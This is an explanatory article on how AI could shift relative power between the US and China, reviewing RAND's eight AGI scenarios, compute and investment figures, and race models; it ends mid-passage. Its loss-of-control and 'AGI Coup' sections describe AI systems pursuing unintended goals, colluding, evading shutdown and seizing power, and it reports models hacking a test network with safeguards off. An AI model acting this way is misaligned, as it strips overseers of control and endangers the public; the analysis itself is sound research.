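# How artificial intelligence could change the relative power of nations over the next decade

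## How AI could change national power, and where countries stand in late 2026

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as writing code, reading satellite images or planning a supply route. Much of a state's strength depends on such work, so governments and researchers study how rapid progress in AI could shift power between countries, especially between the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading systems. Much of this research consists of scenarios, which are detailed accounts of how events could unfold over the next decade or so, who would gain and how each government could respond.

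National power is a state's ability to get what it wants from others and to resist them. It rests on the state's economy, armed forces, technology, information and alliances. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) instead defines it as all the resources and capabilities a nation can use to pursue its goals, including diplomatic, informational, military and economic ones. Resources are easier to measure than influence, but a state can have plenty of them and still fail to get its way. Much of the disagreement about AI is over how far the resources a state has will help it get what it wants.

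Relative power is a state's power compared with other states' power, and it can fall even as the state grows richer and stronger. Suppose that power is measured by the size of a country's economy, that country A starts at 100 and country B at 80, and that both would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI. With AI, A grows by 3 per cent a year and B, which uses the technology better, grows by 8 per cent.

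| | Today | In ten years, without AI | In ten years, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy of A | 100 | 122 | 134 |
| Economy of B | 80 | 98 | 173 |
| A's share of the two together | 56% | 56% | 44% |

AI has made country A richer than it would otherwise be, which is good for its people if they want better medicine and higher wages. But its government is now less able to deter country B from seizing an island, because A could once outspend B by a quarter and B can now outspend A by more than that.

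### The technology and its terms

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system able to do any intellectual task a human can. Not everyone sets the bar so high: CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, asks only for human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans in every field. The line between AGI and superintelligence may be thin. On the reasoning of the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a machine that did every human task at computer speed would already be superintelligent. (US agencies now also write "Super Intelligence", or SI, for AI of any kind, a much wider use of the word.)

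In many scenarios, AGI leads to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does most AI research and so speeds up its own improvement. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that if this happens while training still takes huge amounts of money and energy, countries that start behind may never catch up.

Compute is the computing power, mainly advanced chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so one theft can undo a lead that cost billions. An open-weight model is one that its developer lets anyone download and run. A rival without the weights can try distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the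 outputs of a stronger one. A fast follower is a country that copies new advances soon after others make them.

Governments try to hold such followers back with export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chip-making tools or AI technology abroad. Diffusion is the spread of a technology, either to other countries or among the firms and offices within one country. A leading country loses some of its advantage as the technology spreads abroad, but it turns that advantage into wealth as its own firms and offices adopt the technology. Diffusion matters especially to middle powers, which are countries other than the United States and China that have significant economic or diplomatic influence, such as Japan and India.

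The greatest advantage discussed in this literature is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others and keep that position. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an actor having advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", and Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* starts from that definition. No state has ever achieved this. The prospect can still cause harm, because a government that expects its rival to succeed may consider a preventive attack, meant to stop the rival from gaining a future advantage.

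### Five routes from AI to power

The think tank CNAS argues that a state would have to convert AGI into national power. AGI would need to perform specific valuable tasks, and do so cost-effectively compared with the alternatives. CNAS warns that this could sometimes prove unworkable. It proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance of power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, military capability, loss of control, and political effects.

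Economic growth contributes to most of the other ways AI could change national power. For AI to raise national output, firms and offices have to reorganise their work around it, which takes retraining, new software and sometimes new law. The gain then has to reach the state through taxes, factories that can switch to making weapons, or other countries' dependence on its exports. A country that leads in AI can fail at any of these steps. The firms that make the best use of a model may be foreign, and CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, does not expect the United States and China to be the largest economic winners merely because they lead in frontier models. Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, found that great powers have failed to adapt to a new economic era so often that failure looks like the default. Their cases include Britain in the second industrial era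 and the Soviet Union in the information age.

The historical record is good evidence about the AI of 2026 but weaker evidence about AGI, because AI able to perform all human tasks could do much of the retooling itself. The White House economists, following the economist Robin Hanson, accept that such AI would bring "absolutely explosive growth", though they set that case aside and analyse narrower systems. Other researchers at RAND use the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early AGI lead that becomes lasting, self-reinforcing dominance.

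A state might gain influence over what people abroad read and ask because they rely on its AI models for answers, or because its agencies can run persuasion campaigns on a scale that human staff never could. That influence then has to change people's beliefs, and eventually a government's decisions. Both steps are unreliable, since audiences distrust foreign messages and rivals reply with AI of their own, and it's hard to tell afterwards whether a campaign changed anyone's mind. Reputation also matters a lot. Segal expects that if Washington politicises its dealings with AI firms, partners abroad will mistrust American technology and adopt it more slowly. The harms are hard to see too, which leaves leaders with little urgency to build controls, especially if controls mean giving up a national advantage, according to *The Path of Most Resistance* from Perry World House, an international affairs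 centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

Of the routes from AI to national power, the military one has the most steps. Somebody has to turn an AI system's output into a design, test it, manufacture it, train troops to use it and fit it into plans, and then an adversary has to give way. OpenAI offers a thought experiment about submarines, which deter nuclear attack because they are hard to find. If by 2030 AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, the next ten years would bring a century's worth of ordinary progress. The science of detection would then overtake the stealth of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines before the last of them first deployed. The arithmetic is sound, but it covers only scientific progress. A navy would still have to build the sensors and spread them across an ocean, while the other side also used AI to look for countermeasures.

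Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* considers the "wonder weapons" that people imagine AGI producing, such as a cyberattack that fully disarms an enemy or sensors that reveal its whole nuclear arsenal. These weapons would change war a great deal, but several of the constraints that keep powerful states from turning force into political results would remain. The United States, for example, lost the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite overwhelming technical superiority.

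Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. In that case, having the most advanced AI can reduce a country's power. This can happen only if a state gives a system real authority, for example over an electricity grid or a weapons network, and the system pursues something its operators did not intend and evades their attempts to shut it down. If the damage stays inside the country that ran the system, its rival gains relative power, but if it spreads to the rival, both are weakened. A government that tests every system for a year to reduce this risk will also field each one later than a rival that does not.

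Domestic political effects determine how much of the capacity it gains from AI a state can use. If AI puts many people out of work or concentrates wealth in a few firms, a divided country may be unable to tax the gains or sustain a long contest abroad. CNAS therefore wants Washington to build programmes that cushion the effects on society. A state that shares the gains widely could become more cohesive. The relationship between governments and AI companies also matters. In early 2026, the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, even though, as Segal points out, the company's model Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran at the time. In China, the Communist Party clearly commands the companies, and Segal counts the stability of that arrangement among the country's advantages.

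### Starting positions

The newest estimates of compute come from the research group Epoch AI, which bases them on customs records and Chinese production data and collects them in *Geopolitics of AI*. The usual reference for investment is Stanford University's AI Index, and the website *US vs China* charts its figures. Segal gives the model counts, which are older.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
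| Share of the world's AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Notable AI models, 2024 | 40 | 15 |

All other countries together hold the remaining 18 per cent or so of compute, and Europe produced three notable models. The American share is still rising. Of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026, 78 per cent went to the United States, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker.

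Segal, among others, still uses another pair of figures, 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China, from Epoch AI's May 2025 survey of chip clusters. That dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's cluster performance, so the drop from 15 to 10 per cent doesn't show that China's share fell. The growth of world AI compute is a better reason to expect China's share to shrink. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that doubled its compute in a year would lose nearly two fifths of its share.

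Smuggling makes China's total compute hard to estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in China, but the estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Domestic chip production fills little of the gap so far. Huawei, which designs China's Ascend AI chips, will make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and the share could drop to around 1 per cent by 2028 if China cannot get foreign memory chips. In July, three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres were Chinese, according to Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*.

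The two countries are much closer in the performance of their models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best American models by months rather than years. America's lead is therefore slim, even though its private investors spent 23 times as much as China's. This is partly because the resources needed to reach a given level of ability fall quickly. The report gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of its training data.

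The March figure overstates China's position because it comes from a public leaderboard where users vote on answers, which leaves out models that American companies have built but not released. The investment figure understates China's spending because it counts private money but not state funding. Compute still matters when the gap in model quality is small, because it limits how many copies of a model a country can run at once. That would matter a great deal if the copies were doing research. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as the American firms OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

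No country controls the whole chip supply chain. Nvidia's chips make up over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, but the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, so a war or blockade around Taiwan would hurt both the United States and China. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, by Segal's account, and the United States attracts the most talented ones. The United States will keep that advantage only if researchers still want to move there and the US government lets them in.

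Much of the compute in these national totals belongs to private companies. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI was more than $109 billion in 2024. Countries without such companies depend on those that have them. Clancy and Naugle propose measuring AI sovereignty as the share of a country's AI compute and frontier models that comes from its own sources. They compare a country with a low share to an air force that buys its jets abroad and flies from borrowed airfields. The cut-off of foreign access to American models in June 2026 lends some support to that comparison.

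### Hacking and code-breaking in December 2026

Two episodes from the first days of December 2026 show that frontier AI is already relevant to things states care about. The first is a hacking test. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, measures how well AI models break into simulated company networks called cyber ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results from one of them. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but Zero Energy had none. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got through in all 12 runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of model use. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol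 failed every time. Until April, no model had beaten even the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

Intrusion of this quality used to require scarce experts, which gave an edge to states that employed many of them. At $168 an attempt, the scarce resource is now access to a model with its safeguards off. The developer has that access, its government may be able to demand it, and a foreign intelligence service could try to steal it. The test overstates what the models would achieve against an alert opponent, because the institute had disabled their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended.

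The other episode concerns cryptography, which protects military orders and bank transfers. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which the US standards agency NIST adopted to withstand quantum computers, because those use different mathematics. Both companies told the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

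Officials had already issued two statements on 2 December that did not quite match. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a joint statement with two other federal bodies the same day, it found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) presents both statements together.

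Whether Washington tried to stop the research is disputed. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), based on a week of conversations in Washington and San Francisco, reported that the Trump administration had asked the labs to pause, partly for fear that China would steal the work. It also reported that the NSA scrutinises and occasionally slows unreleased models. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the agency has since disputed the reports of a requested pause. The companies' statement mentions no such request, and it endorses cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

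According to VandeHei, the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough compute. If so, stolen findings would be worth less to a country with a tenth of the world's compute than to one with seven tenths. The advantage would also be short-lived, because governments and banks would change their codes, though an eavesdropper could still decrypt old messages it had stored. Nobody disputes that two private companies came to hold knowledge that a state would normally classify, and that the government learned of it because they chose to report it.

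### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast gives the probability of an event by some date, such as a 30 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2028, and anyone can check how good a forecaster is from a long enough record of forecasts. A scenario describes one way events could unfold and what would cause them, and its writers need not think it likely. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes futures chosen for the size of their impact, even though some may be unlikely. CNAS assumes a world in which AGI exists or is imminent, without judging whether or when it will arrive, and works through four phases, from both powers pursuing AGI to both having it.

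Readers easily mistake a scenario for a forecast, because detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five happening is about 17 per cent. An unlikely scenario can still be useful. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants face an acute crisis during the transition to a transformed world and work out what it means for the United States, with someone playing the National Security Advisor. Such an exercise can expose a missing plan or a muddled chain of command even if the crisis never happens.

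A scenario exercise can't show how much to spend on fixing a weakness. A planner needs probabilities for that. Spending $50 billion to remove a 5 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar loss breaks even. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the same protection is worth $100 million. CNAS recommends that Washington better track the inputs to AGI and performance thresholds in frontier systems, which would improve forecasts, and also run a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

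## RAND's eight futures, sorted by who builds AGI and who gains

In a July 2025 RAND report, Pavel and colleagues describe eight short futures, sorted by how many actors build AGI and which states gain power as a result. They chose futures with very large effects over likely ones, arguing that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify planning for it.

### How RAND built the scenarios

The team first reviewed the academic literature, found it thin, and added statements from companies, technologists and journalists. They then interviewed 26 AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers about a draft set of scenarios, and revised it afterward.

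The draft had five futures, which differed mainly in whether people manage to govern AGI. Only The Corked Bottle kept its name in the final eight, so the interviewees never judged most of what RAND published. The report's main idea, that the outcome depends heavily on centralisation (how few actors develop AGI), also came from the interviews. Pavel and colleagues say interviewees raised it regularly. The interview script may have encouraged them, since it included questions about what would follow if private firms led development or the US government took it over.

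Expert views on this subject also become outdated quickly. *AI and Geopolitics*, an earlier RAND paper (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), reported a consensus that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI. Little more than a year later, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that few people had heard of, wiped $1 trillion off American technology shares (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*).

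The structure of each scenario comes from assumption-based planning, a method that RAND developed for the US Army, whose planners had to look up to 30 years ahead and could not trust current trends to continue. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divide it into five steps:

1. List the important assumptions behind a plan, which are those whose failure would force a change of plan.
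2. Find plausible events that could break each assumption within the period the plan covers.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less secure.
4. Define shaping actions, which help an assumption hold or, if it is an unwelcome one, help it fail.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare for the failure of an assumption.

Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, gives the example of a dinner date on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost, booking the table is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour in advance to lend a car is a hedging action.

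Planners normally use the method to test a plan they already have. Pavel and colleagues had no plan to test, so they used it to work out what would have to be true for each future to happen. They state these assumptions but don't list signposts for each scenario or recommend policies based on them. Many signposts follow directly from the assumptions, however, and events since July 2025 are already relevant to several.

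### The eight scenarios

| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose | AGI development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race closely (decentralised)** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor leads (centralised)** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

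In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads," companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI. The United States and its allies come out ahead because they adopt it fastest and jointly keep chips and data from their rivals. Defensive uses keep pace with offensive ones, so the military balance holds. In "Cold War 2," the United States and China reach rough parity. In "The Wild Frontier," AGI turns out to be cheap, or somebody steals or publishes the weights, and states exhaust themselves dealing with everyone who now has it. In "The Corked Bottle," a serious accident leads to a treaty restricting AGI.

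The centralised row includes The New '90s, in which the United States regains the kind of dominance it had after the Soviet collapse, and Authoritarian Advantage, in which AGI favours dictatorships. In the second, China uses AGI to monitor its citizens and replace low-skilled workers, and wins influence in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East by offering surveillance technology and shared compute. The United States struggles with unemployment, disinformation and unrest. Pavel and colleagues add that AGI could give autocrats the honest advice that frightened subordinates withhold. But developers who fear the ruler could train a model to flatter, so this would require a ruler who wants honest advice.

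In the AGI Coup, AI systems take power for themselves. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears that it is falling behind for good and takes radical action, perhaps by threatening to seize Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues compare this with Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941 under American economic pressure. They note that China has reasons for caution that Japan lacked, namely nuclear weapons and deep ties to the world economy. A mistaken belief that AGI will settle the contest could still start a war.

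### Cold War 2 and The New '90s

In Cold War 2, the United States and China build AGI of roughly equal quality. Each tries to deny the other chips and research, and to tie third countries to its own systems. Both deploy autonomous aircraft, ships and submarines while tension grows around Taiwan and the South China Sea, where a misjudgement could start a war that neither government wants. The rivalry leaves little room for joint safety work, though Pavel and colleagues think openness about AI programmes and unofficial talks between experts could reduce the danger. RAND counts this future as a gain for America's adversaries, even though the United States might grow much richer, because it loses its economic and military edge.

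The scenario depends on AI knowledge spreading enough for China to match American AGI, and on the cost of chips, data centres and electricity keeping almost everyone else out. The world would be moving towards The New '90s if Chinese models fell steadily further behind, and towards The Wild Frontier if small firms began to train frontier models.

Until the summer of 2026, the evidence for parity was growing. Stanford's index put the gap at 2.7 percentage points in March, and Caixin Global's (2026) summary of the same index lists 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, compared with 40 and 15 for 2024. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, called it the best open-weight model and probably the most capable Chinese one.

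The evidence from December is less favourable to China. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, reports that no Chinese model is among the top ten in the latest ranking from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is twelfth with 47. Part of the change comes from the test, which Artificial Analysis revised in late October to add real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth on the old version. 祁, who runs an AI business, thinks that what matters is whether a model can work alone for a long time on hard problems, and that the new version reflects this better. If that is right, the older tests made the two countries look closer than they were.

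Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind American ones, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. That would be slightly more than the average lag since 2023, which is seven months on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, with a range of four to 14 months. The assumption of parity in models is therefore weaker than it was in July 2026, but it hasn't failed. Parity in compute is much further off, since the United States has acquired about seven times as much compute as China since 2022.

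The New '90s requires a longer American lead. AI in this scenario is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so Washington decides it is too dangerous to spread. The government takes direct control of development, in close partnership with the companies, and decides who else may have access. Rivals are more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in using it. American AGI speeds up research in materials, biology and manufacturing. Pavel and colleagues also assume that the systems do what their operators intend and that the disruption doesn't undermine the state. They concede that their historical analogies, such as Britain's early lead in the industrial revolution, are weaker here.

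The hacking test and the cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 make an advantage for attackers look more plausible than it did in July 2025. It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders would win if both had the same models.

Most of the scenario's other assumptions look weaker. China lags by well under a year on average. The scale of chip smuggling suggests that export controls still let many chips into China. American companies still depend on Taiwan to make their chips. The evidence about partnership with the government is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted Washington about the cryptographic weaknesses, but the Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

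Believing in this future could also be dangerous. Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that an all-out race, driven by belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage, would itself threaten American security. They recommend that Washington make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop counters to rivals' AI-enabled weapons, measures that would be useful whoever reached AGI first.

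### When companies, armed groups or AI systems gain power over states

The Wild Frontier depends on AGI being cheap and easy to copy. In this future, states face political radicals, criminals with expert hacking tools and corporations that rapidly automate jobs, possibly all at once. Developers who take fewer precautions also release systems that malfunction. The evidence that advanced AI can spread this way has grown. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A criminal group may therefore need to wait only a few months for abilities that only the leading companies once had, although running a large model still takes a lot of hardware.

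States might come out of such disorder with less control over the technology but more power over their citizens and companies. In "Decentralised mayhem", one of ten endings in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a research group strips the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model in December 2027. Hackers then use copies to extort money from retailers and local governments. By mid-2028, the European Union has a cyber police force with emergency powers, and the United States, the EU and China have banned the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

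None of RAND's eight futures ends with companies dominating governments, even though RAND's 2023 paper sorted its four scenarios by who controls AI and began with American companies. The Centre for Future Generations covers this possibility in "Silicon blackmail", in which Europe's offices and public services depend on the AI agents of five American firms by 2028. Two have already suspended operations there over regulation, and the other three hint that they will leave too unless the rules are relaxed. The European Commission refuses, and within weeks firms begin to pause their services. Meanwhile, the American economy is booming, so the companies have gained power over foreign governments while strengthening their own country.

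The threat works because Europe has no good substitute. In that story, the United States has nearly ended open-weight development, whereas in December 2026 European firms can download models only months behind the best. Open weights therefore make company dominance less likely but The Wild Frontier more likely. A government that restricts them to keep AI from criminals will also depend more on the companies that remain.

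The AGI Coup begins with companies using AI to speed up AI research until their systems are clearly superhuman. Firms and armed forces hand them more and more work because the cautious ones fall behind. The systems pursue goals that nobody intended, coordinate with one another and become so essential that people cannot turn them off, even after noticing something is wrong.

Pavel and colleagues give four assumptions for this scenario. First, capable AI systems have to develop goals that conflict with human interests, and experiments with trained agents provide some evidence for this. Second, human oversight has to fail, perhaps because people defer to machines when decisions are fast or hard to check, or because developers rely on AI to supervise stronger AI and the errors build up. Third, the systems have to collude, which early research suggests language models might be able to do. Fourth,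 the systems together have to be able to overthrow governments, though Pavel and colleagues don't try to explain how.

All four have to hold, so the coup can be no more likely than the least likely of them. But humans could also lose control without any collusion, if they kept giving AI systems authority because the systems run things more efficiently, until humans no longer made the important decisions. A practical test for either route is whether a bank, a power company or an army could still operate for a week with its AI systems switched off. If it could, operators would still have the option of shutting the systems down.

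Recent hacking results make it more plausible that AI systems could seize infrastructure. They are weak evidence that the systems would try to do so without being told to, because the models were following instructions when they broke into the test network. Evidence that developers could reliably detect and correct unintended goals would count strongly against the scenario.

### The Corked Bottle

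In The Corked Bottle, an AI malfunction damages critical infrastructure badly enough to frighten governments into a treaty that restricts AGI development and allows international monitoring of their data centres. RAND compares it to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and China both sign the new treaty and then evade its terms. Each watches the other for a scientific breakthrough, a jump in economic growth or new infrastructure that could reveal a secret programme. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be safer if neither cheated. The scenario is in the "halted" column, but it describes a large slowdown.

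The accident has to happen while only a few actors can build AGI, and it has to be serious enough to change policy. A less harmful warning might be enough. In "Diplomacy", another scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, safety tests on an American model reveal hidden risks and prompt a pause, and a second incident in 2027 adds to the pressure for joint monitoring.

Inspectors can still find frontier development because it takes very large, expensive data centres. The spread of open-weight models is a bigger problem for the treaty, because monitoring data centres does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. If an accident happened five months after a dangerous model first appeared, an open equivalent might already be available. Falling training costs or a government's refusal to admit inspectors would also be signs that the assumption was failing.

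Official concern hasn't ended the competition. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that both the United States and China had expressed worries about AI while China was closing the technology gap. Whether the two countries could negotiate a lasting halt depends largely on how well each could check the other's compliance.

### Does centralisation decide who gains?

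Pavel and colleagues call centralisation perhaps the most crucial factor in AGI development. If AGI is very expensive, or if governments control the chips, few actors can build it, and a lone leader can decide who else has access. If many actors build it, nobody can keep it from reckless or hostile users. Officials can influence centralisation through export controls, rules on who may do AI research, and funding for either a few developers or many, which makes it convenient to plan around even if other factors matter more.

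All four outcomes appear in both the centralised and decentralised rows of the grid, so a planner who knows only that one actor leads can't tell whether the United States will gain or lose. The New '90s and Authoritarian Advantage differ in which country benefits, while in The AGI Coup people lose control of the technology. Centralisation might still make some outcomes more likely than others, but the grid gives no probabilities.

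Several scenarios also fit their rows poorly. The AGI Coup is in the row for a single leader, yet it begins with several companies racing to build AGI. Cold War 2 counts as decentralised although it has only two main builders. In Authoritarian Advantage, China benefits mainly from how it uses AGI, and it might benefit just as much if other countries had built AGI too. The democracies in the first scenario win partly by restricting access to chips, which makes development more centralised.

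Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the two axes are not independent. Rivalry leads governments to impose export controls, which reduce the number of builders. Cheaper training increases the number of builders and makes the controls less effective. Centralisation is therefore partly a result of the geopolitical contest, even though it is supposed to explain that contest's outcome.

How centralised AI is today depends on what one counts. Gul describes three leading American developers competing with a changing group of dozens in China. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, but anyone can download a model that is a few months old. A state that wants exclusive use of AI has to control the developers, the compute and the downloadable models, because controlling only the newest models would give it just a short head start.

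The most serious doubt about the claim is how much a head start is worth. Pavel and colleagues say it is unclear whether technical leadership brings a geopolitical advantage, because a fast follower might gain as much as the leader. Suppose a new AI system takes ten years to spread evenly through the leader's economy. A follower that starts seven months later and spreads it at the same speed stays behind by about 6 per cent of the full benefit. If the follower needs only eight years, it overtakes the leader before the end of the third year.

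This example assumes that the follower has enough chips to run the system widely, though Pavel and colleagues note that a shortage of compute could stop it from catching up. It also assumes that the benefits arrive slowly. A seven-month lead matters much more if the leader can use it to read a rival's secret messages, or if AI is improving itself so quickly that the gap in ability keeps growing. 祁 thinks self-improvement may already partly explain why American models have pulled ahead, and says American companies are trying to make their models harder to learn from. If both trends continue, being a fast follower will become harder.

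### What the grid leaves out

Pavel and colleagues assign no probabilities to the futures. Their interviewers asked which of the draft futures seemed most likely and which seemed most desirable, but the report contains no count of the answers. Sullivan and Feldman add more dimensions with a grid built on three questions, which makes the categories finer but doesn't show how likely each one is.

The outcome columns are also defined from Washington's point of view. Cold War 2 is a bad result for an American official who wants to keep a lead, but a Chinese official might regard parity as a success. Mushroom Cloud Computing does give China a motive, fear of economic strangulation and of losing control at home, but other countries appear mostly as allies, markets or places where the two powers compete. India, for instance, might be content with either leader if it could buy AI from both, and might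 most fear having to choose between them. RAND Europe (2025), in a paper with the Centre for Future Generations, instead asks how AGI could reshape geopolitics and whether Europe is prepared.

The missing outcome that matters most to such countries is one in which both superpowers gain at everyone else's expense. Pavel and colleagues mention it as a possible fifth column, but they fold it into the first two because such gains often favour one side. This hides how much other countries could lose. Suppose the United States has 30 per cent of world power, China 20 per cent and all other countries 50 per cent. If the shares become 42, 28 and 30 per cent, the ratio between the two leaders does not change, but the rest of the world loses two fifths of its share. Compute is already more concentrated than power would be in this example, since the United States and China have together acquired about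 82 per cent of the world's supply since 2022.

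## A race to superintelligence with no agreement

In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, Amadori, Alfour and colleagues (2025) expect the contest between the superpowers to end in one of three ways if AI advances quickly and no international agreement restricts its most dangerous forms. One country permanently dominates all the others, a trailing country attacks to prevent that, or people lose control of AI, which could mean human extinction. RAND, by contrast, does not say which of its eight futures governments are heading for.

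### From automated research to three endings

AI research still depends on people to choose experiments and judge results. Amadori and colleagues argue that once AI can do this work, the quality of a country's best AI will determine how fast it can build a better one. The leader would then improve faster than its rivals, so its lead would keep growing. They conclude that how good each side's strongest AI is at AI research would determine its progress in every strategically important technology, including weapons.

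Governments that accept this reasoning will race for a decisive strategic advantage. A trailing government may realise that it is going to lose and has one last chance to disrupt the leader's programme. If it doesn't attack, or its attack fails, the leader builds superintelligence, which it may or may not be able to control.

The conclusion depends on seven premises. Amadori and colleagues discuss what happens if AI progress plateaus. The other consequences below follow from the structure of the argument.

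| Premise | If it is false |
|---|---|
| No agreement stops the development of dangerous AI | Governments can slow the race, provided they can check on one another |
| AI automates the bottlenecks of AI research | Progress may plateau, and many other sources of power matter again |
| A lead in AI research keeps growing | Followers catch up, and several countries have similar AI |
| Much better AI brings overwhelming military power | The leader grows richer but cannot dictate to a nuclear-armed rival |
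| Governments believe all this | Companies may still race, but states have less reason to attack |
| A trailing state can see that it is losing | It may miss its last chance to attack, or attack because of a false alarm |
| The leader may fail to control its AI | The race ends in dominance or war |

A plateau would make the future harder to predict, because power would no longer depend mainly on one factor. Amadori and colleagues warn that weaker AI could still produce disruptive weapons, including some that undermine mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Mass unemployment could concentrate power among very few people. AI could also produce persuasive messages tailored to each voter, and they think democracies are especially vulnerable to such manipulation. They also think middle powers would lose bargaining power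 if foreign companies automated their economies.

### The race in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) had already described such a race month by month. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In their scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, follows close behind.

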